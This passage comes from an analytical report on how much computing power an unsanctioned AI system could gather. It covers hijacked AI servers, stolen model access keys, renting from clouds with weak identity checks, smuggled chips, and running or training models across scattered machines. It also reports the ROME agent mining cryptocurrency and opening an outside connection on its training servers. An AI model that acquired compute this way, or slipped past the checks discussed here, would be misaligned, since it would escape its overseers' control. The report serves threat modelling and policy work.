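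The 3,400 servers counted for PoeLLM are also a running total, which can be well above the number active on a given day. Pickai, a smaller botnet that spread through flaws in the image-generation program ComfyUI, shows the difference. XLab's *Pickai* reports that the team registered one of the botnet's unused command addresses in March 2025 and saw nearly 700 infected servers in total. On two days when the main command servers seem to have failed, more than 400 contacted the address, which XLab believes was the true number active in a day. If the same proportion of PoeLLM's victims were active, the daily number would be about 1,900.

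If one in ten of those had a card as fast as an RTX 4090, they would have about 60 H100e in total, or about 640 if all of them did. The processors would add only about half an H100e. Pickai's 400 servers would have about 130 H100e if each had one such card, which is more plausible for them because image generation normally needs a graphics card.

Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes another campaign, in which malware mines Monero and Conflux on hijacked machines and routes other people's internet traffic through them. Routing traffic is the same business GreedyRat runs on TV boxes, and it does not require an AI chip.

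### Stolen access to hosted models

Attackers can also steal access to hosted AI models, a practice the security industry calls LLMjacking. They obtain a company's login or access key, and the provider bills the company for the attackers' usage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have received fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and that criminals trade the credentials on underground markets.

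A $300,000 bill run up in one month equals the cost of renting about 140 chips nonstop at $3 an hour each. The thief probably uses less compute than that, because the price of a hosted model also covers the provider's other costs and profit. The thief also doesn't control any chips. They can send questions to the model but can't load a different one or train it, and the provider can cancel the key as soon as somebody notices.

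An unsanctioned system could use a stolen key to connect a local agent to a cloud model for free. The agent could then use a much stronger model than hijacked PCs could run, but the company running the model could log the agent's requests.

Gateways are attractive targets because a single one may hold keys for several models. Microsoft (2026) published advice on securing them in August. Criminals don't always use the models they reach. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers took over gateways connected to Amazon's hosted-model service to mine cryptocurrency.

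### Two criminal cases

In January 2024, Ukrainian police, supported by Europol, arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts. A cloud provider had alerted Europol a year earlier. Europol put the proceeds at more than $2 million, and Ukrainian police said the suspect had created over a million virtual servers, which are simulated computers that share a physical machine. That is about $2 per virtual server, so most must have been very small or very short-lived, and the total is almost no guide to how many physical machines were involved.

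In the US, Charles O. Parks III obtained cloud computing through fraud rather than hacking. Prosecutors said he used the names of companies he had set up to get more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021, and never paid for it. He mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024 and was sentenced in August 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

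At $3 to $4 per A100 per hour, the $3.5 million in the Parks case would rent an average of roughly 150 to 200 A100s, or 47 to 63 H100e, over eight months. Some of the money probably went on ordinary servers and storage, which would lower the estimate, while cheaper graphics cards could raise it. One person with no botnet may therefore have had about as much AI compute as the largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0.

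### An agent that mined on its training machines

All of these cases involve human criminals. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a research team linked to Alibaba, describes the closest known case of an AI system taking compute for itself. The team was training an AI agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and had given it tools for running code.

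Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs, and the team found from the agent's logs that they coincided with the agent running code. The agent had also opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. According to the team, the agent had no instructions to mine or to open the connection, and both were side effects of training an agent to use tools freely.

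The account is short and comes only from the developers, who didn't report how many chips the agent used or how much it mined. It doesn't show that the agent wanted money or more compute. Mining took capacity away from the agent's own training, which a system trying to improve itself would avoid. The agent didn't have to break in to reach the chips, because the team had already given it access. Any developer whose agents can run code on AI servers is in a similar position. In this case, a firewall detected the activity after the team's monitoring of the training had missed it.

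### The most anyone has held

The table compares the cases on one scale. Each computing-power figure depends on an assumption about the hardware, and each duration is a minimum, either for some of the machines or for the campaign.

| Case | Reported size | Nominal H100e at one time | Known duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay | thousands of servers | about 1,000 | 7 months, some machines |
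| ShadowRay 2.0, largest cluster | over 1,000 machines | up to 48 | not known |
| PoeLLM | over 3,400 servers in total | about 60, at most 640 | 6 months, campaign |
| Pickai | over 400 active in a day | up to 130 | 10 weeks, campaign |
| Parks | $3.5 million of cloud services | 47–63 | 8 months |

The figure for the first ShadowRay campaign assumes that attackers held all 3,000 servers at the same time. Oligo thought similarities between the infections pointed to the same attackers, probably an established group, but didn't show that one operator controlled every cluster. If one operator controlled a fifth of the servers, it had about 200 H100e. If the average server had five A100s instead of one, the total across all 3,000 servers was nearly 5,000 H100e.

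If the hijacked computing power amounted to 1,000 H100 equivalents, it would match 125 servers with eight H100s each, or 0.002% of the AI chips sold by late 2026. The chips would cost about $25 million at Epoch AI's average price, a fortieth of the headline value.

Much more computing power was exposed than criminals are known to have taken. If each of the 230,000 Ray servers that Lumelsky and Elbaz counted had one A100, together they would have about 72,000 H100e, or 0.14% of the chips sold by late 2026. Assuming one A100 per server overstates the computing power of decoys and test machines and understates that of large clusters.

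These records cover only the hijackings that somebody discovered. Miners are relatively easy to find because they connect to known pools and keep processors busy, while a hijacker running a model on a few idle chips would leave neither sign. Larger hijackings are harder to hide, because the owners lose more money. An H100 rented at $3 an hour costs about $26,000 a year, so the owners of 1,000 hijacked H100s would be losing about $26 million a year and would have good reason to investigate.

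## Renting from clouds with weak checks

In late 2026, renting one H100 costs about $2,500 a month, and providers have too many customers of that size to look closely at each one. An unsanctioned system could therefore rent a little compute without much trouble. Renting 1,000 H100 equivalents, about as much computing power as hijackers probably held in the largest known attack on AI servers, costs around $2.5 million a month. A system trying to rent that much would probably run out of money before an identity check stopped it.

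### Who rents out chips

Outside the hyperscalers, the biggest sellers of AI computing power are the specialist clouds, or neoclouds. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* names CoreWeave, Crusoe, Core Scientific, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale as the leading companies. Some smaller competitors only resell capacity they rent from others. Marketplaces let private owners, from small data centres to gamers, list machines for rent by the hour. Token-based networks do the same, but record the deals on a shared ledger and often pay owners in the network's own cryptocurrency.

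The computing power of companies that report to investors is the easiest to measure. CoreWeave, for example, had the equivalent of 0.85 million H100 chips (H100e) at the end of 2025. Converge Digest reports that Nebius had 170 megawatts of active power at that time, or about 155,000 H100e if its ratio of chips to power matched CoreWeave's.

Revenue gives a rough estimate of how much computing power all the specialist clouds rent out. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* puts their revenue at about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026. At $1.50 to $3 per H100e per hour, and about 2,190 hours in a quarter, they were renting out 1.8 to 3.7 million H100e. Six companies earn the vast majority of that revenue. If the rest earn 10 to 20% of it, the small clouds and resellers have 0.2 to 0.7 million H100e. This method is cruder than counting chips, but the chip count is also weak. In April 2026, Epoch AI found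 that it had overstated the chips of owners it doesn't track individually by about 1 million H100e because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's.

Estimates of the marketplaces' capacity are mostly guesswork. The middle estimate for consumer graphics cards includes 13 million high-end ones. If owners rented out one in a thousand of these, marketplaces would offer about 3,000 H100e of gaming cards. Token-based networks report their own machine counts, and a network that pays owners for being online gives them a reason to register cards they don't have.

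| Sellers | Basis for the estimate | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| All specialist clouds | revenue of $12 billion a quarter | 1.8–3.7 million |
| CoreWeave alone, end of 2025 | power and company reports | 850,000 |
| Nebius alone, end of 2025 | 170 megawatts | 155,000 |
| Small clouds and resellers | 10–20% of the revenue (assumed) | 0.2–0.7 million |
| Gaming cards on marketplaces and token networks | 0.1–1% of high-end cards (assumed) | 3,000–30,000 |

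Announced projects make the market look bigger than it is. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked about 2.1 million Grace-Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer server design, at the start of July 2026. Of these, 100,000 were running, 309,000 were being installed, and 1.66 million had only been announced. Providers in the index also differ widely in size. Voltage Park, an American cloud, had 24,000 chips of the H100's generation, while E2E Networks in India had 1,024 newer ones, or about 2,600 H100e. A customer who wanted 1,000 H100e from a cloud of E2E's size would need about two-fifths of those chips.

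### Prices and the shortage of 2026

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds and up to $12.29 at hyperscalers. The expensive offers are usually servers with eight linked H100s, while some of the cheapest are interruptible, meaning the provider can take the chip back at any time. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* cites a market median of about $3.39. The article appeared on the website of Akash, a token-based network that advertised its own H100s at $2.73.

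Chip rental prices jumped in spring 2026. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that the spot price of a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Its premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80, which means the H200 rose 55%, from $2.03 to $3.15. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for the H100 and described a rush to rent chips from both hyperscalers and specialist clouds. It attributed the demand to the growth of Anthropic's products, the popularity of open-weight models and newly funded AI companies. After a 40% rise, a renter with a fixed budget gets 29% fewer chips.

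Rental prices have risen for newer chips and fallen for those released before 2020. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released since 2024 and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips from 2020 to 2023. For older chips, it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The providers and models in each group change from month to month, which may account for part of these changes.

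### What a month costs

The table uses 730 hours a month and counts both the B200 and the B300 as 2.5 H100e. The Amazon price is for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance. It comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Price used | Dollars per H100e per hour | 1,000 H100e for a month | 10,000 H100e for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listed H100, October 2026 | 1.49 | $1.1 million | $11 million |
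| B200 spot price, April 2026 | 1.98 | $1.4 million | $14 million |
| Median H100 | 3.39 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| Amazon, prepaid | 5.97 | $4.4 million | $44 million |
| Highest hyperscaler price | 12.29 | $9.0 million | $90 million |

The first row is unrealistic for either quantity because the cheapest machines are scattered and too few. The median row is a better guide, though a large customer could negotiate a lower price by signing for a year or more.

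Few of the criminals in the earlier sections could have paid these bills. GreedyRat's estimated income of $70,000 a month would rent 28 H100s at the median price. The $58 million that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to mining malware over 12 years would rent 10,000 H100e for just over two months. By contrast, the sum of about $1.5 billion stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea, would rent 10,000 H100e for five years.

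An unsanctioned system might also earn money by doing real work. Renting a server with eight H100s costs about $27 an hour at the median price, less than many freelance programmers charge. If the copies running on rented chips earned twice their rent every month and spent it all on more chips, a budget of $10,000 would reach about $2.5 million in eight months. That assumes customers would keep buying more work from a seller they know little about. If a system could manage this, money would no longer be the main limit, and identity checks would matter much more.

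### What the rules require

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying banks' know-your-customer approach to computing. The US government would require providers to check customers who rent more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold over time to cover only frontier model development. Egan and Heim argued that renting allows finer control than selling chips because a provider can limit what a customer uses and cut off access at any time. But a threshold aimed at frontier training would miss most of the compute an unsanctioned system could afford to rent. Even 10,000 H100e is under 2% of what SpaceXAI had in December 2025.

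In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including small ones. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, or foreign clouds that don't resell American services. The department had not made it binding by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

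ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that without such a scheme the US government can't know who is renting chips. The available estimates support this. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) estimated that Chinese companies might be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Its author knew of no provider that shared such figures with the public or the government.

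The US rule in force since 19 November 2026 controls the chips directly and covers the customers who rent them only indirectly. Before it, US export controls did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. The Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export controls, took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will supply "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

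"Significant" means a Total Processing Performance above 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system. The rule also covers chips that an owner bought for another purpose and later rents to such a customer. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

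This rule does not cover an unsanctioned system with no link to an embargoed country, however much computing power it rents. Nor does it cover a Chinese customer with 500 H100s, if the data centre supplies no others. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, point out that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule may still make large rentals harder to hide, because cloud providers must find out who ultimately owns their biggest customers to be sure they are complying.

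China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to check the real identities of users of many services, and the large Chinese clouds ask customers to verify their identities. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that develop or use AI systems, but it doesn't require companies that rent out chips to identify their customers.

### Small orders and large ones

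A server with eight H100s rents for about $20,000 a month at the median price, an ordinary expense for a start-up or a university laboratory. Tens of providers compete for this business, and a check that takes days would drive customers to a rival. No American rule or proposal covers the combined amount that one customer rents from different companies. A legal duty to verify every customer would make it harder to get through, but false documents and front companies defeat such checks at banks, which have had decades to improve them.

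Large orders work differently. Contrary Research reports that clouds sell most of their compute through long take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Many buyers won't sign until they have seen the chips in a building, and lenders won't finance the chips until a customer has signed. A buyer of 10,000 H100e would therefore have to satisfy a sales team and often a bank.

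The shortage has strengthened the sellers' position. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of signed orders in the third quarter of 2026, about nine years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $3.66 billion. Customers paid it $2.1 billion in advance that quarter. Newcomers without a credit history have to compete with these customers for the remaining capacity.

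Access to a few thousand chips has sometimes been much quicker. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) reports that by 2025 CoreWeave's customers could start thousands of H100s within minutes. This applied to approved customers when chips were available. A rental probably starts to attract attention between a few hundred and a few thousand H100e, a range that includes the American limit of 760 H100s. Renting 760 costs $1.9 million a month at the median price, so an unsanctioned system would need a large income before its rentals drew questions.

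Legal risk also disrupts large deals quickly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the November rule. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis cite reports that banks had paused loans for related projects and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

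### Smuggled chips as a test case

Chips smuggled into China are the best-measured example of AI hardware outside official view. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of all the AI chips sold by then, and several hundred times what the hijackers in the first ShadowRay campaign probably held.

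Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling was detected, a rate partly borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The total is eight times larger at 10% than at 80%. The median by this method is 530,000 H100e.

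The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells. The ranges for 2024 are 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 75 dealers and about 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these dealers, which raises the total to roughly 145,000, not far from the 169,000 it published for 2024. Over both years the method gives about 700,000 H100e.

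Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that estimate to 2025.

| Year | Chips, CNAS and ChinaTalk | Chips, Epoch AI | H100e, CNAS and ChinaTalk | H100e, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
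| Total, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The totals differ by 23% in chips but 47% in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newer models. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's dealer method also relies partly on it, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. As another rough check, CNAS researchers found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

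Customs records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100e shipped through one country.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At CoreWeave's ratio of chips to power, that is about 1.4 million H100e. This is within Epoch AI's interval and covers most of an additional year of smuggling, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap isn't evidence of smuggling, because China records where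 goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. They reply that servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach.

This record is encouraging for someone who wants to hide chips, but smugglers had advantages that an unsanctioned system would lack. Their customers were willing to pay well above list price, and selling the chips inside China is legal. The chips also ended up in the data centres of companies that could supply power and staff.

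Electricity demand can expose hidden chips, though not always in time. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Grunewald finds that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company orders far more AI chips than its business seems to need and still gets them.

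Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it couldn't find about 50,000 of them, worth around $1.7 billion. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses.

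## What scattered machines can run and train

Gaming cards in separate homes can run small AI models at perhaps 60% of the efficiency of data-centre chips with the same rating. The figure drops to about 5% for models too large for one card and about 10% for training. These estimates are rough. Efficiency drops because machines that share a job have to exchange data, and home connections carry it thousands of times more slowly than the links in a data centre.

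Four things make it hard to do useful AI work on a captured chip. One is the limited memory of a single card. An owner can keep the rest of a large model in main memory and copy it over in pieces, but the copying takes too long. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues calculate in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) that a model with 175 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits per parameter, would need 11 seconds per token on a single card even if the card computed infinitely fast.

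Spreading the model over several machines avoids the copying but adds latency, the delay before data arrives. A message between two homes takes tens of milliseconds however fast the connection is. For large messages, bandwidth, the amount of data a connection carries per second, also matters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second. Chips in one data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and separate servers exchange tens, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. Home machines also drop out without warning, and their part of the work is lost.

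### Splitting a model by layers

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers for every token and passes on a changed list of the same length. One machine can therefore hold the first few layers and send its results to a second machine, which holds the next few. Borzunov and colleagues put the list at only 24 kilobytes per token for the 175-billion-parameter model.

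A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each fills 500 gigabytes, so it needs about 42 graphics cards with 12 gigabytes free on each. If each hop to the next card takes 40 milliseconds, one token takes 42 × 0.04 ≈ 1.7 seconds, not counting computing time. A 1,000-token answer takes 28 minutes, and an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to finish a task needs almost two days.

Only one card works on a given text at any moment, so the others can work on different texts. Memory limits how many texts can be in progress at once. For each one, the cards store data about all the earlier tokens, called the attention cache, to avoid processing them again. Borzunov and colleagues put this cache at 9.6 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens in a 175-billion-parameter model. If the 42 cards have 16 gigabytes each and use 12 for parameters, they have 168 gigabytes left in total, enough for 17 texts, which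 together produce 10 tokens per second. Many newer models store about an eighth as much per token, which would allow 140 texts and 83 tokens per second, but each text would still advance at one token every 1.7 seconds.

Fewer, larger machines generate text much faster. Six desktops with 128 gigabytes of unified memory each could hold the same model with a quarter of that memory kept free. The six hops needed for each token take 0.24 seconds, so each text would grow by about four tokens per second.

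### What Petals measured

Borzunov and colleagues built a working system of this kind, Petals, and first described it in *Petals* (2022). Volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a user's computer finds the quickest chain of machines that covers them all. The table gives Petals' speeds with BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters stored at 8 bits. The researchers simulated the connections in the middle three rows. Delays are round-trip times, and the last column is for batches of 64 short texts that the model processes without generating new text.

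| Machines | Connection | Tokens written per second, each user | Tokens read per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A100s in one server | internal links | 2.46 | 280 |
| 3 A100s in separate servers | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.71 | 254 |
| 3 A100s in separate servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 | 112 |
| 10 RTX 3090 gaming cards, 10 users | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.34 | 17 |
| 14 assorted cards in homes and universities | 100–1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 | 179 |

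Bandwidth hardly affected the speed of text generation. Cutting it tenfold while keeping the delay short slowed the three A100s only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second. Raising the round trip to 100 milliseconds then added 0.21 seconds to each token, close to the 0.20 seconds that four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds would add (three to reach the servers in turn and one to return). Processing large batches of input, which moves far more data, slowed with both lower bandwidth and longer delay.

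The setup in the last row is the closest to a captured pool. Its 14 machines were in Europe and North America, and four were behind firewalls. Their cards had about as much total memory as the three A100s and roughly one and a half times the nominal compute. They read text 64% as fast, so each unit of nominal compute did about two-fifths as much work as in a single server. They wrote text far faster than a single card fetching the model from main memory, which could write at most 0.18 tokens per second.

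Petals also recovers when a machine drops out. The user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, so a replacement can rebuild the lost attention cache from that copy. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on four cards, using a text of 1,024 tokens. Making one transfer in 1,000 fail slowed Petals from 10.7 to 7.8 steps per second. Software that started again after each failure ran at 0.5 steps per second, because only about 2% of attempts get through 4,096 transfers without a failure.

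A long chain of home computers would need this protection constantly. If machines stay online for three hours on average, a chain of 42 would lose one about every four minutes, or every 150 tokens.

### Larger models and slower links

Rented servers are much better suited to splitting a model than home computers. A participant in a forum debate about rogue AI agents made a rough calculation for a 10-terabyte model (10 trillion parameters at 8 bits) on 20 servers with eight H100s each. It assumes the model uses a quarter of its parameters on each token and links between servers carry 1 gigabyte per second. The table repeats the calculation for the same servers at a home upload speed, and for the trillion-parameter model on 42 gaming cards rated at 0.1 H100e each.

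| Step | 20 servers, 1 GB/s | 20 servers, 60 Mbit/s | 42 gaming cards, 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent per token | 32 KB | 32 KB | 8 KB |
| Tokens per second the link can carry | 30,000 | 230 | 920 |
| Half of that, for imperfect use | 15,000 | 115 | 460 |
| Operations per token, each machine | 250 billion | 250 billion | 12 billion |
| Trillion operations per second, each machine | 3,750 | 29 | 5.5 |
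| Peak, trillion operations per second | 15,800 | 15,800 | 200 |
| Share of peak used | 24% | 0.2% | 3% |

The forum estimate was a respectable 20 to 25% of peak. The 160 chips would cost about $400,000 a month at the median rental price, so anyone with that much could run a very large model across ordinary cloud servers. A model that uses fewer of its parameters per token would do worse, because each token needs less computing but the same amount of data.

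On home connections, the H100s would sit idle more than 99% of the time. The gaming cards do better because a weaker chip needs less data to stay busy. But the 3% figure for the gaming cards assumes about 770 texts in progress at once, and the attention cache leaves room for at most 140. At that limit, the cards would run at 83 tokens per second in total and use only 0.5% of their peak.

### Models that fit on one card

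When the whole model fits on one card, each machine runs its own copy, and only the question and the answer cross the internet. Together they take up a few kilobytes for a typical task. If a machine drops out, only its own task is lost.

Scattered cards still lose some efficiency, because each one must hold its own copy of the model in memory. Sixteen RTX 4060s have roughly the nominal compute of one H100. If they run a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, each card uses 6 gigabytes for parameters and has 2 left for the texts in progress, or 32 across all sixteen. The H100 holds one copy and has 74 gigabytes left. If memory is full and memory bandwidth limits speed, the gaming cards together produce about a third as many tokens as the H100. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives equal output. The gaming cards also compare better on short texts, which need little cache.

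A captured pool of machines would therefore work best running thousands of separate small agents. It could also generate text for training. In reinforcement learning, the copies of a model that attempt tasks can be a few steps out of date, so the machines running them don't have to wait for the latest update. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports the first large experiment of this kind, in which volunteers around the world helped train a model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines in that run and says the ones generating text used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training.

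### Why training normally needs fast links

During training, a model predicts text and a program calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the errors. The result is called the gradient and contains one number per parameter. Usually, every machine has a copy of the model and works on different text, which is called data parallelism. After each step, the machines average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps the copies identical.

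Home connections are too slow for this exchange. Epoch AI's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving a 32-bit number for each parameter at 60 megabits per second takes about eight days. The model needed roughly 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

All the machines also have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single failure stops them all. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip with an identical one and resume from a saved copy, but in a pool where machines leave every few minutes, a run that restarted after each departure would hardly advance.

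### Sending less, less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a 2023 training method, lets each machine train alone for many steps before averaging its total change to the model with the other machines' changes. Epoch AI reports that machines can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which cuts the data they send by up to 500-fold.

The loss grows with the number of machines, because the copies learn different things while they train separately. Going from one machine to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to 10,000 machines, a little over four eightfold increases, and gets a factor of about six. Nobody has tested DiLoCo at that size. *SPICE* (2026) reports that a newer method, in which each machine sends fewer numbers to more partners, limits the loss as the number of copies grows.

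Machines can also compress what they send. The Covenant-72B run, the largest so far, used a method called SparseLoCo that divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Every number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. Each machine saves what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next update. The machines also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

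Both methods require each participant to hold the whole model, so gaming cards can't be used for large models. The alternative is to split the model by layers, as Petals does. During training, though, the machines have to send data in both directions for every token. Avraham and colleagues calculate that one 4,096-token text in their 8.6-billion-parameter model produces 671 megabits at each boundary between machines. They redesigned the model to reduce that data to about a hundredth of its size.

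Splitting a model by layers across machines gets easier as the model grows. Doubling the model's width doubles the data sent between machines per token but quadruples the computing, so sending data takes half as much time relative to computing. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites this result in arguing that training over the internet may be further along than many researchers realise.

### The runs so far

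The table compares four training runs over the internet. A common rule estimates total operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last column compares each total with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for the largest models of 2025. That figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than those models.

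| Run | Parameters, billion | Chips | H100e | Operations | Share of the largest runs of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 | up to 112 H100s | 112 | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 | about 160 B200s | 400 | 5 × 10²³ | 0.08% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 | mostly gaming cards, 330 contributed machines in all | about 40 | 3 × 10²² | 0.004% |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 | 48 A100s | 15 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |

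Prime Intellect organised the INTELLECT-1 training run on computers from 30 providers on three continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes servers with eight H100s each, connected by links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. The servers trained alone for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates, which took under 2 minutes within the United States and almost 8 worldwide. With servers around the world, the chips ran at 36% of their peak speed, compared with 43% when the servers didn't communicate. Meta got 38 to 43% from 16,000 H100s in its own clusters, according to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025). When four of INTELLECT-1's 12 servers dropped out at once, the team had to go back to a saved copy.

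The model was weak even for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 37.5%, while Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 46.9%. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable overall as a 1.5-billion-parameter model released around the same time and trained with similar compute.

Anyone with a server of eight B200 GPUs could help train Covenant-72B. The organisers paid contributors through a blockchain and tested whether each update improved the model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that an average of 17 servers contributed to each round. The servers spent 20 minutes per round computing and 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

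Lidin and colleagues say that no server used more than 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads. That is hard to reconcile with the reported time of 70 seconds, because each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The reported time would fit 500 mega*bytes* per second, or 500 megabits per second for each of a server's eight chips. Unless the servers downloaded most of the data while computing, the run relied on connections of several gigabits per second, which few homes have.

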